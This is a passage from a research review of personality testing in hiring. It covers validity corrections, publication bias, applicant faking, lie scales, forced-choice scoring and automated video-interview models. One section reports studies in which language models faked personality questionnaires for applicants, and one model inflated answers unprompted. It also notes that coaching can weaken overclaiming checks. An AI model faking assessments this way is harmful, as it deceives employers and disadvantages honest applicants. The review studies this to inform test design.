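With an observed correlation of 0.12, this gives about 0.20. When correlations are small, the formula does little more than multiply them by U.

The dispute is over where U comes from, not over the formula. Calculating U requires the spread of scores among applicants, which normally only predictive studies have, because they test people before hiring them. Concurrent studies test current employees. Meta-analysts therefore calculated an average U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to every study in their collection. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80% of those studies were concurrent.

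In a concurrent study the employees took the test after the company had hired them, so the company cannot have selected them on it. It selected them on something else, such as an interview. That narrows their test scores only to the extent that the test and the interview pick out the same people. For example, hiring the top 30% on an interview removes about 74% of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in interview scores. If the interview and the test correlate at 0.5, the variance that remains in the test scores is:

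1 − 0.5² × 0.74 = 0.815

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance, about 0.90, so U is only 1.11. Sackett and colleagues found no two common types of selection method that correlate much above 0.5. Personality traits correlate only about 0.1 on average with cognitive ability, so hiring the top 30% on a cognitive test would shrink the spread of employees' personality scores by less than 0.5%.

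In a hypothetical meta-analysis of 100 studies of similar size, 20 are predictive with a U of 1.6, 80 are concurrent with a U of 1.05, and all have an observed correlation of 0.20. Correcting each group by its own U gives an average correlation of 0.23, while applying 1.6 to all 100 studies gives 0.31. A real meta-analysis of cognitive tests in Europe used a U of 1.61, although 78% of its studies had tested current employees. Its corrections, including one for unreliable ratings, raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62.

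Sackett and colleagues concluded that researchers without a sound estimate of U should not correct for range restriction. They accept that this may make some figures slightly too low because they think that is better than making them much too high. Largely for this reason, the estimate for cognitive tests fell from 0.51 in a widely cited 1998 summary to 0.31. The estimate for conscientiousness fell from 0.31 to 0.21, though the revised figure also draws on different studies.

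Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disagree in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. They argue that the original basis for hiring may correlate very highly with the new test, perhaps up to 0.90, and that employers who hire 30% of applicants or fewer are not unusual. They also reanalysed Sackett and colleagues' figures and concluded that the method behind them understates the effect of range restriction in concurrent studies.

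In a second critique, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) dispute the contrast between predictive and concurrent studies. They point out that older meta-analyses found similar correlations in both, which would be odd if range restriction were severe in one and negligible in the other. They also argue that lacking a good estimate of range restriction doesn't justify assuming there is none. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national norms for the test, then reduce it somewhat because people who apply for the same job resemble one another.

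Sackett and colleagues reply that range restriction can be serious in a concurrent study only if the company hired very few of its applicants and chose them using something very similar to the new test. They find it implausible that the typical study in these meta-analyses met both conditions. They seem right about personality, since few of the companies are likely to have chosen their staff using anything close to a conscientiousness test. The objection that concurrent and predictive studies give similar correlations is harder to answer, although the two kinds of study differ in other ways that could hide a difference in range restriction.

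The outcome of this dispute matters less for the Big Five than for cognitive tests. Oh, Mendoza and Le themselves estimate that the typical spread of personality scores among employees is about 90% of the spread among applicants, compared with about 70% for cognitive tests. Under the formula above, correcting for this would raise the estimate for conscientiousness only from 0.21 to 0.23, and the estimate for cognitive ability from 0.31 to 0.42. Formulas designed for indirect selection give somewhat higher results, but no plausible correction makes conscientiousness a strong predictor.

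### Few studies of real applicants

The shortage of predictive studies is a more basic problem than the choice of correction. Employers want to know whether a test given to applicants predicts their later performance, but most of the research has tested people who already had the job and had nothing to gain from a high score.

In *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022) searched for articles published since 1980 that compared people's own conscientiousness scores with supervisors' ratings of their overall performance. Across 102 samples with 23,305 people, the average correlation was 0.17. They made no corrections because most studies lacked the information needed to do so properly. Only three reported what share of applicants the employer hired. Adjusting for unreliable ratings the way Sackett and colleagues did would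 raise the correlation to about 0.22, which is close to their estimate.

Conscientiousness had an average correlation with job performance of 0.14 for applicants and 0.18 for current employees, and of 0.15 in predictive studies and 0.18 in concurrent ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the test may well predict performance about equally well for applicants and employees. But the applicant figure comes from only ten samples with 2,497 people, and its 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true correlation should fall, is −0.01 to 0.29. Only about 12% of the studies tested real applicants and measured their performance later. None of these also gave the applicants a cognitive test, so we can't tell from them what conscientiousness adds to one.

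Watrin and colleagues are wary of treating the small difference as good news. Other research shows that many applicants fake their answers, and a score that still predicts performance may do so partly because it reflects the ability to work out what the employer wants. They also suspect that some weaker results have gone unpublished, because companies that sell personality tests have plenty of applicants' data and good reason to publish favourable results, yet such studies are scarce.

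### Missing results

*The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) reanalysed 113 samples from an earlier meta-analysis to look for signs of missing results. The average uncorrected correlation between conscientiousness and job performance was 0.16 overall, 0.19 in the 67 samples from journal articles, and 0.12 in the 46 from other sources, such as dissertations and unpublished reports. One would expect this pattern if journals and researchers prefer clear positive results.

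They then used several methods to estimate what the average would be if no results were missing. One of these is called trim and fill. Small studies give more scattered results than large ones, but the results should fall about equally above and below the true average. If there are too few low results, trim and fill adds mirror images of the unmatched high ones and recalculates the average. It added 22 samples, and the average fell to 0.13. Most of the other methods gave between 0.12 and 0.14, and one gave 0.09. Kepes and McDaniel conclude that the literature overestimates the correlation by around 30%.

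These methods can mislead when true correlations vary between settings, as they do here, because real variation can also make the results look lopsided. Watrin and colleagues ran similar checks on their own collection and found no meaningful bias, but they had included only journal articles, so they could not compare journals with other sources. The direct comparison between 0.19 and 0.12 is probably the stronger evidence, although the studies may differ in other ways. If the true uncorrected average is 0.12 to 0.14, correcting for unreliable ratings gives about 0.15 to 0.18. The estimate of 0.21 is therefore more likely to be somewhat too high than much too low.

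### What a correlation of 0.21 buys

If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half for performance is:

½ + arcsin(r)/π

If two applicants are chosen at random, the chance that the higher scorer will turn out to be the better worker is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between scores and job performance and the arcsine is in radians. That chance is about 57% for r = 0.21 and about 64% for a structured interview, which has a correlation of 0.42.

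A gain of seven percentage points over chance can be worth a lot to a large employer. Suppose a company has 5,000 applicants for 1,000 jobs and hires the 1,000 who score highest on conscientiousness. On average, they score 1.4 standard deviations above the applicant mean. Since the correlation between conscientiousness and performance is 0.21, their expected performance is 0.21 × 1.4 = 0.29 standard deviations higher than if the company had hired at random. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $10,000 a year per employee, the test brings in about $2,900 a year per hire, or $2.9 million a year in total, which is far more than a questionnaire costs.

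A small error in the correlation can greatly change this estimate. At 0.17, roughly the figure after Kepes and McDaniel's adjustment, the same calculation gives a gain of about $2.4 million. Kepes and McDaniel argue that inflated correlations can lead organisations to overestimate the value of a selection system by millions of dollars. The example also assumes that the company would otherwise hire at random, which few companies do. If the company already interviews people well, the test's value is the improvement over those interviews, which may be close to zero.

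A conscientiousness score predicts very little about any one applicant's performance. Someone one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness, at about the 84th percentile, is expected to perform 0.21 standard deviations above average, which is only the 58th percentile. The 95% range around that prediction runs from about the 4th percentile to the 98th, and the applicant has a roughly 40% chance of performing below average. If an employer rejects everyone in the bottom half on the test, about 43 of every 100 people it rejects would have been in the top half for performance.

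Using all five traits helps only a little. Squaring a trait's correlation with performance gives the share of the differences in performance that the trait accounts for. For conscientiousness, that share is about 4%. If the five traits did not overlap, their shares would add up to about 8%. Even using a much higher figure of 15%, Kevin Murphy, another of the editors in Morgeson and colleagues, argued that the Big Five reveal little about who will perform well or badly.

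Murphy contrasted this with cognitive tests, which researchers then thought accounted for 20 to 25% of the differences in job performance. The gap has since narrowed because estimates for cognitive tests have fallen. The revised correlation of 0.31 implies about 10%, and a newer meta-analysis of studies from this century, which Sackett and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.23, or about 5%. Even structured interviews account for only about 18%. Like nearly everything else an employer can learn before someone starts work, personality scores are weak evidence about an individual.

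## Can applicants' own answers be trusted when a job is at stake?

Applicants, unlike the employees in most studies of job performance, have something to gain from a high score, and they can usually tell which answers would help them.

Suppose an applicant reads the statement "I am a reliable worker" and marks 5, for "strongly agree". She may be reliable. She may sincerely overrate her reliability, perhaps because she has never worked with anyone more careful. Many people think somewhat better of themselves than their colleagues do. Or she may know that she often misses deadlines and mark 5 because she wants the job. Only the last of these is faking, and it depends most on what is at stake. Employees who take the test for research also misjudge themselves, so the usual correlations between test scores and job performance already include the effect of that error.

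Exaggeration distorts a ranking of applicants only when some exaggerate more than others. If every applicant added half a point to their conscientiousness score, the ranking would stay the same. How much applicants exaggerate depends on how willing they are to do it and how well they can guess what the employer wants.

### How much applicants exaggerate

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.45 standard deviations on conscientiousness and 0.44 on emotional stability, but only by 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. A gap of 0.45 means the average applicant scored higher than about 67% of non-applicants. The pattern differed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants raise their scores on the traits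 they think the job requires. Questionnaires written to measure the Big Five showed larger gaps than older ones whose scales researchers had sorted into the five traits afterwards.

These studies compared applicants with people who weren't applying for a job, and the applicants might really have been more conscientious. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test twice, once as applicants and once when little depended on the result. People still scored higher as applicants. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion, according to ITB Academic Tests' overview of the research, *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026).

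People's rank order changed too, but less than in experiments that instruct people to fake. Watrin and colleagues note that honest and faked scores correlated below 0.50 in some of those experiments. The studies that tested people as applicants first, as is normal in hiring, found more faking than those that tested them under low stakes first. People who have already given honest answers may try to stay consistent with them.

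Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, estimated how many people fake, which an average rise in scores doesn't show. They asked people who had applied for a job to retake the same test honestly. Since scores vary a little by chance, they counted only people whose first score was higher by more than a set margin of error. Depending on the margin, 30 to 50% had raised their scores. This method misses anyone who repeated the exaggeration the second time. Asking people directly gives similar results. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, cites research in which 32% of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires and 15% admitted giving outright false answers.

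### How a few fakers can take all the jobs

Watrin and colleagues point out that if only three of 100 applicants fake and they win all three vacancies, the employer has based every hire on an invalid score. Suppose the 100 applicants take a conscientiousness test scored from 1 to 5, and honest answers would give an average of 3.4, a standard deviation of 0.6 and a highest score of 4.8. Three applicants whose honest score is 3.4 fake their answers, score 4.9 and get the jobs. The average rises by less than 0.05, so the employer could easily overlook the faking.

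The average score has risen by only 3 × 1.5 / 100 = 0.045 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The scores the company receives still correlate about 0.92 with the scores honest answers would have produced. By both measures the results seem almost unchanged, but three average applicants have displaced the three most conscientious ones.

Faking is much more common than this in practice. Suppose fakers and honest applicants are equally conscientious, but 40% of applicants fake and each faker's score rises by one standard deviation. The average score then rises by 0.4 standard deviations, close to the figure from Birkeland and colleagues. If the company selects the top 10%, about 80% of them will be fakers. An honest applicant's chance of selection falls from 10% to about 3%, while a faker's rises to 20%.

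The company itself loses much less. The honest scores of the people it selects average about 1.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 if nobody had faked. Faking can therefore be very unfair to honest applicants even when it does the employer little harm.

Screening out only very low scorers reduces the unfairness, and ITB Academic Tests suggests this may be a better use of the test than picking the highest scorers. In the same example, if the company rejects only the bottom 10%, an honest applicant's chance of passing falls from 90% to about 85%.

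### The 2007 dispute

In Morgeson and colleagues (2007), five psychologists, all former journal editors, debated whether employers should use these questionnaires. They agreed that employers should expect applicants to fake and probably can't prevent it, but disagreed about how much harm faking does. Their main objection was that the scores predict performance poorly whether or not anyone fakes. They advised employers to reconsider using published self-report questionnaires and urged researchers to look for alternatives.

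Deniz Ones and colleagues replied that hundreds of studies and dozens of meta-analyses supported the use of personality tests in hiring. They argued that several traits together predict performance better than any one of them, and that there was little evidence that faking ruins the scores' predictions. Morgeson and colleagues answered that only studies that test real applicants and measure their performance later should count as support. Watrin and colleagues quote that line with approval.

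Later evidence favours Morgeson and colleagues on this last point, because results from employees seem to make the tests look better than they are. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) found an average correlation with the outcomes of 0.17 when little was at stake and 0.13 when a job was. Those figures come from different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways. In matched studies, the gap was much wider, at 0.27 against 0.12. This means that if two people are chosen at random, the chance that the higher scorer turns out better falls from about 59% to 54%. Range restriction among the applicants could explain part of the gap.

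Ones and colleagues were right that the scores still predict something. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (2025), a critical review, also concludes that faking makes the scores less valid but still somewhat useful for prediction. Researchers still disagree about how small a correlation is worth having, and the answer depends on what else the employer could use.

Some psychologists go further and argue that faking well is a useful skill, since it takes insight to work out what an employer wants. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) tested one version of this idea with 66 studies of 46,265 people. Those with higher cognitive ability got higher personality scores in selection, but not when nothing was at stake. The effect was small, with a correlation of about 0.08 for conscientiousness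 in real selection. If cognitive ability correlates 0.31 with performance, this effect adds only about 0.08 × 0.31 = 0.02 to the correlation between the personality score and performance, and an employer that already uses a cognitive test would gain nothing from it.

### Warnings and lie scales

The cheapest countermeasure is to warn applicants that the employer may detect false answers and act on them. ITB Academic Tests cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Moon and colleagues in which warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations, about half the rise in conscientiousness scores that Hu and Connelly found. But a warning can make honest, self-critical people anxious, and it would be false to claim that the test catches all faking. If warnings mainly restrain the more scrupulous applicants, they may even give the boldest fakers an advantage.

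Lie scales are meant to detect faking. They contain statements that sound admirable but are hardly ever true, such as "I have never lied in my life", and a person who agrees with many of them is suspected of faking. But according to Hogrefe, people who agree also tend to be more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. Some really do behave unusually well, and others read "I have never stolen anything" as a statement of principle and forget the sweets they took as a child. Lowering the personality scores of people with high lie scores therefore removes some real differences in personality along with the faking. Studies have found that this correction doesn't improve the prediction of performance and sometimes makes it worse.

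Even a fairly good lie scale would flag many honest applicants. If 400 of 1,000 applicants fake, and the scale flags 60% of the fakers and 20% of the others, it flags 240 fakers and 120 honest applicants. A third of the people it flags are therefore honest, and it misses 160 fakers.

In an overclaiming test, applicants say whether they are familiar with facts or concepts, some of which are invented. Hogrefe reports that claims to know the invented ones correlate positively with cognitive ability, so this method could penalise some more able applicants.

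A questionnaire can also ask for things the employer could check. Exaggerating is riskier in answer to "How many hours of overtime did you work last month?" than to "I take on extra work". Another option is to reword statements so that neither answer sounds better, though ITB Academic Tests warns that very neutral wording may make a test worse at identifying people at the extremes of a trait.

### Forced-choice tests

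In a forced-choice test, the applicant chooses between statements that sound about equally good, for example that she is reliable or that she solves problems well. She can't claim both, so she has to either guess which one the employer values more or answer honestly. A 2023 meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues, which ITB Academic Tests summarises, suggests that people still fake on these tests, but generally less than on ordinary rating scales.

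The format creates a scoring problem. Suppose each question contains five statements, one for each trait, with emotional stability in place of neuroticism. The applicant ranks them by how well they describe her. The top statement earns 4 points for its trait, the next earns 3, and so on down to 0. The points for each question add up to 10, so after ten questions every applicant has a total of 100.

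Ana is at the 80th percentile for conscientiousness and the 90th for the other four traits. Ben is at the 40th percentile for conscientiousness and the 20th for the other four. If both rank the statements honestly and consistently, Ana ranks the conscientiousness statement last every time and scores 0 out of 40 for that trait, while Ben ranks it first and scores 40. An employer selecting for conscientiousness would therefore hire Ben, although Ana is far more conscientious.

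Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a person's own traits are strongest, but not how that person compares with anyone else, which is what an employer needs to know. The fixed total also distorts the correlations between traits, since any points gained on one must come from another. With five equally variable scores, the average correlation between them has to be −0.25, however the traits are actually related.

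Quasi-ipsative tests loosen the fixed total, for instance by asking for only a partial ranking or by leaving some answers out of the score. Newer scoring models deal with the problem more directly. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, use one called Thurstonian item response theory. It assumes that each statement appeals to a person to a certain degree as a description of herself:

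Appeal = a × the person's level on the trait

The number a measures how strongly the statement reflects the trait, and it is negative if the statement describes the low end of the trait. The greater the difference in appeal between two statements, the more likely the person is to choose the more appealing one. The model estimates a for every statement from many people's answers, then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's choices.

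Suppose one pair is "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily", and a is 1 for both. The choice depends on conscientiousness minus extraversion, so a person high on both traits and a person low on both will answer alike. If the first statement is instead "I put things off", for which a is −1, the choice depends on conscientiousness plus extraversion, and the two people will answer differently. Together the two pairs reveal the level of each trait as well as the difference between them.

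Any applicant can see that "I put things off" is the wrong answer. Pairs with such an obvious wrong answer give the most information about how people compare with one another, but they are also the easiest to fake. Developers can instead pair statements that differ in how strongly they reflect their traits, though each question then usually provides less information.

Another worry is that forced-choice tests might partly measure intelligence, because working out which of two attractive statements an employer prefers takes some thought. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between cognitive intelligence and the big five* (Martínez, Lado and colleagues, 2025) examined this for quasi-ipsative tests, using 27 samples with 133,946 people. The traits' correlations with cognitive ability were mostly between −0.02 and 0.10, and 0.18 for openness, similar to those from ordinary questionnaires. The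 researchers also calculated that adding the traits to a cognitive test improves predictions of job performance.

That second result depends on how well the tests predict performance. Martínez and colleagues cite corrected correlations of 0.38 and 0.39 for conscientiousness in quasi-ipsative tests, compared with 0.23 to 0.26 for ordinary questionnaires. If this advantage is real, it is the best argument for the format. But the higher figures come mostly from earlier meta-analyses by members of the same group, and the separate meta-analysis that found 0.38 covered only 613 people. They are also corrected correlations, and they aren't directly comparable with the more cautious estimate from Sackett and colleagues, which used a different method.

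Applicants may also dislike forced-choice personality tests. They already react less favourably to personality tests than to other assessments. In *Improving Reactions to Forced-Choice Personality Measures in Simulated Job Application Contexts*, Borman, Dunlop and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to make the forced-choice format more acceptable.

### When a language model fills in the test

Applicants can now paste a job advert and a test's questions into a chatbot instead of working out for themselves which answers the employer wants. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper two personality tests, one easy to fake and one harder, and compared their results with students'. On average, GPT-4 did better than 99.6% of the students on the easy test and 91.8% on the harder one. Most of the other models matched or beat the students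 on the easy test but did less well on the harder one. Hogrefe reports that in this study and a follow-up, forced-choice tests were generally harder for both people and models to fake, especially those that used whole phrases.

Chatbots aren't always better than people at faking, however. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT did not consistently beat the adults. Coaching made it less likely to claim knowledge of things that don't exist, which is a common check for faking, so an applicant can weaken that check by mentioning it in her prompt.

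Okada and colleagues tested nine newer models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set, answering once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted all five traits in the desirable direction, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. The researchers then put the same 60 statements into 30 forced-choice pairs closely matched for desirability, and only four of the 45 shifts remained significant. The forced-choice scores reflected the invented people's traits somewhat less accurately, but most correlations with those traits were still at least 0.50.

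This evidence for forced choice is weaker than it looks because the instructions asked only for a good general impression, whereas a real applicant would usually name the job. Two statements can be equally admirable in general but differ in value to an employer who wants a salesperson, and pairing them doesn't hide that difference. GPT-4's success on the harder test in Phillips and Robie's study is a reason for caution.

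Models can also struggle to tell what a particular employer wants. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5-chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a questionnaire for software engineers and compared their answers with reference answers. The correlation was 0.78 for DeepSeek-R1 but between 0.16 and 0.53 for the rest. Most models agreed with nearly every attractive statement, whereas the reference answers gave only 3 out of 9 to "I long for success". The study used one questionnaire and ran each model once, so it shows little about hiring tests in general. But it suggests that looking like an ideal worker isn't always enough when the employer wants a less obvious profile.

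A language model may make an applicant's answers more flattering even if the applicant doesn't ask it to. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy rather than the Big Five. When the prompt said only that the answers were part of a selection process for a job at a psychological treatment centre, most of the models' answers scored lower on these traits.

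None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. The good results for forced choice therefore apply to weaker models than the ones applicants can now use.

Applicants' actual use of AI is harder to measure than how much it could help them. In surveys cited by Hogrefe, 29 to 38% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI on a recruitment assessment. But *Testing After ChatGPT*, by Dabdoub and Pool, found in large samples of real applicants that average scores on one personality test and two cognitive tests had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This makes widespread, successful cheating on those tests unlikely. It doesn't rule out a smaller number of cheats at the top of the list, who would barely move the average, as with the three fakers in 100. The comparison would also miss people who used to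 exaggerate unaided and now get a chatbot to do it.

If AI use spreads, it will weaken the argument that successful faking reflects a useful skill, because the software will supply the skill. Employers can set time limits or use browsers that block other programs, as Phillips and Robie suggest, and some test systems record when an applicant leaves the page. But an applicant can photograph the questions with her phone without leaving the page, and a long pause before an answer may only mean that she is thinking.

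## Can software judge the traits from a video interview?

Employers who use personality questionnaires depend on what applicants choose to claim. Automated video interviews are meant to avoid this by scoring how applicants talk and behave. But the software learns from labels that come from people, either applicants' own questionnaire scores or interviewers' ratings. The two often disagree, so the choice of label matters a great deal.

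### What the person knows and what the observer sees

The psychologist David Funder proposed in 1995 that an accurate judgement of personality requires four things. The person must do something relevant to the trait, and the observer must be able to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. A very orderly applicant's files would be evidence of the trait, but the interviewer can't see them on video. If she mentions a checklist she wrote in her last job, one interviewer may miss the remark and another may take it as a sign of fussiness.

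Simine Vazire, another psychologist, argued in 2010 that people and their observers have different blind spots. A person knows her own hidden worries, but she can't see her own face and has reasons to think well of herself. Self-reports should therefore be more accurate for inner traits such as emotional stability, and observers more accurate for visible traits and those on which nearly everyone wants to look good. Most people would rather admit to being quiet than to being unreliable, so observers may be better judges of conscientiousness if they see behavior that reveals it.

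Two meta-analyses found that ratings by people who know someone predict job performance better than that person's self-reports do (Connelly and Ones, 2010, *An Other Perspective on Personality*; Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011, *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*).

This advantage probably doesn't extend to strangers watching a video. A colleague has seen the applicant meet or miss dozens of deadlines, while an interviewer hears her describe one of them when she is trying to make a good impression. Colleagues may also see much of the same work as the supervisor who rates her performance, which would help their ratings predict the supervisor's. The two meta-analyses are a good argument for asking former colleagues to rate an applicant, but they don't show that an interviewer's ratings, or software that copies them, would do as well.

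### How Hickman and colleagues built their models

Hickman and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the two labels, using 1,073 mock interviews with 324 online workers and two samples of American students (432 and 317). The interviews averaged about three minutes for the online workers and about seven in both student samples. Most participants also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. At least three raters watched each recording and scored the person on a ten-item questionnaire, with two items for each trait. Doctoral students rated the online workers and undergraduates rated the students, all after one to two hours of training.

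Software then turned the words, voice and face into numbers. It counted total words, long words, words in 70 categories such as anxiety and agreement, and many individual words and two-word phrases. It also measured various features of the voice, the strength of 19 facial movements, and how much pairs of these movements occurred together.

With so many features and so few people, some features will match the labels by luck. If a developer had 300 people and 1,000 features that were pure noise, the best of them would still correlate at about 0.2 with extraversion in that sample. Hickman and colleagues dealt with this by using elastic net regression. Like ordinary regression, it gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score. But it also penalises large weights. In simplified form, it chooses the weights that minimise:

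Squared prediction errors + λ × [α × sum of absolute weights + (1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights]

The setting λ controls how heavy the penalty is, and α controls its form. An α near 1 drops many features by setting their weights to exactly zero, while an α near 0 keeps nearly all the features but shrinks their weights.

The researchers checked the models by nested cross-validation. They divided each sample into ten parts and set one aside. Using only the other nine, they tried 100 combinations of λ and α and compared them with a further ten-way split. They then trained a model on all nine parts with the best combination and used it to score the people in the tenth. They repeated this until they had scored every part. No one's data helped build or tune the model that scored them, so a feature that matched the labels by luck would not improve the model's results.

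### Two labels, two results

Models trained on self-reports produced scores that correlated with the self-reports at only 0.12 on average, while models trained on interviewers' ratings produced scores that correlated with those ratings at 0.40. The table gives the averages for each trait. (Averaging over traits instead of samples gives 0.10 and 0.41.) The table's last two columns come from a fourth sample of 99 students who did the same interview twice, typically 11 days apart.

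| Trait | Self-report and interviewers | Model and self-report | Model and interviewers | Retest, self-report model | Retest, interviewer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

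The models trained on self-reports failed to predict conscientiousness, the trait with the best record of predicting job performance. The models trained on interviewers' ratings did much better. Of 100 people whom such a model scored in the top half for conscientiousness, about 64 would also be in the top half of the interviewers' ratings. For extraversion, the figure is about 73. But the interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness barely correlated with the applicants' self-reports (r = 0.09).

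Some of this was predictable, because an interviewer's rating depends on the same few minutes of behaviour that the software measures, while a self-report draws on years of experience outside the recording. The interviewers' ratings were also noisy for some traits, which limits how well any model could match them. For emotional stability, correcting for this noise would raise the average only from 0.27 to about 0.36.

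Hickman and colleagues judged the models against the agreement between two human raters, which averaged 0.46 in the sample of online workers. By this standard, the extraversion models did better than a human rater and the conscientiousness models did about as well. But the standard is too lenient, because the researchers compared the software with the average of several raters, which contains less random error than one rater's scores. A single extra rater in that sample would have correlated at about 0.58 with the average of the three original raters, and only the extraversion models did better than that.

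The retest figures for extraversion and conscientiousness, 0.70 and 0.65, are not far below those of ordinary questionnaires. For emotional stability, the interviewer-trained scores were unstable, at 0.23. The self-report scores were very stable, at 0.76, but barely related to what people said about themselves. The self-report models must have been measuring something that stays the same from week to week but has little to do with emotional stability. It could be the natural pitch of a person's voice, though the study doesn't identify the cause.

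To estimate whether another company's software would give an applicant the same score, the researchers compared two models trained on different samples, each scoring a different one of the two interviews. For the interviewer-trained models, the scores correlated at 0.66 for extraversion and 0.53 for conscientiousness, but only 0.31 for openness, 0.19 for agreeableness and 0.05 for emotional stability. Two products built the same way from different recordings could therefore give applicants nearly unrelated emotional stability scores.

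### What the extraversion score is made of

In all three models trained on interviewers' ratings, people scored higher on extraversion if they spoke loudly and quickly, used more words, and varied more in how strongly they smiled. On average, the models gave 38% of the weight to the voice, 34% to the words and 28% to the face and head. The share for words was 17.5% in one sample and 60% in another, although the models reproduced the interviewers' ratings equally well in both.

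Talkativeness, energy and a mobile face are reasonable signs of extraversion. But all three conscientiousness models also gave higher scores to applicants who said more words, although word count is less obviously relevant to that trait. Someone who talks for longer therefore gains on both traits. When the researchers used the models from the first student sample to score the second, the software's extraversion and conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.61, compared with only 0.27 for interviewers' ratings of the same people and 0.10 for their self-reports. The software's conscientiousness score correlated equally, at 0.54, with the interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness and of extraversion. An employer who used that score to find diligent people would largely be selecting talkative ones.

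It is also unclear whether applicants can fake such scores, as Hickman and colleagues acknowledge. Talking longer, louder and faster does not seem very hard to learn, and a candidate who knew about these four cues could practise them.

### New questions and new sources of text

Some suppliers train a model on one set of interview questions and let each client write its own. Hickman and colleagues simulated this by applying each sample's models to the other two samples, which had different questions. The average correlation for interviewer-trained models fell from 0.40 to 0.37, and stayed at 0.64 for extraversion and 0.44 for conscientiousness. For models trained on self-reports, it fell from 0.12 to 0.07. So models of interviewers' impressions carry over to new questions fairly well, at least among students and online workers with no job at stake.

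Using a model on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on is riskier. IBM used to sell Watson Personality Insights, which estimated personality from language using models trained on Twitter posts. *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2019) tested it on transcripts of video interviews. Its openness scores agreed weakly with self-ratings, and its agreeableness scores agreed weakly with both self-ratings and observers' ratings. The study found no evidence of validity for extraversion or conscientiousness. The correlations for neuroticism were negative, so an employer using the scores to find calm people would have favored anxious ones. The product still returned a full set of trait scores, so a customer could not have noticed the problem from the output.

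A simpler approach skips training and counts words from a fixed list for each trait. *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)* (Cronje, 2025) compared such a program with 15 trained raters on 161 mock interviews. The program scored the six HEXACO traits, and its overall correlation with the raters was 0.29, with large differences between traits. A crude word count can thus recover part of a rater's impression, so moderate agreement between software and raters is less impressive than it sounds.

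### Asking about the trait directly

The questions asked in an interview affect how much evidence it provides about a trait. According to trait activation theory, people show a trait mainly in situations that call for it. Asking candidates how they ran a long project may therefore reveal more about their orderliness than asking how they spent the summer.

Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond traditional interviews*, had 710 people answer eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness in a mock video interview. Their models again predicted observers' ratings better than self-reports, explaining 32% of the variation in observers' ratings of the two traits (a correlation of roughly 0.57) and 12% of the variation in self-reports (roughly 0.35). The self-report correlation was still far higher than the 0.13 and 0.01 that Hickman and colleagues found for these traits.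 The models predicted each trait better from answers to questions about that trait than from answers to the other questions. When people repeated the interview seven months later, the scores were somewhat stable but fell short of the reliability that employers need for selection.

*AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset from a larger project by some of the same researchers. For this dataset, 646 American adults applied for an imaginary management traineeship and answered two general questions and four about particular HEXACO traits. At least three of 12 raters, each with nine hours of training, scored every participant on scales that describe what low and high levels of a trait look like. The raters ranked people consistently, with reliabilities between 0.79 and 0.88 for their averaged ratings of the four traits.

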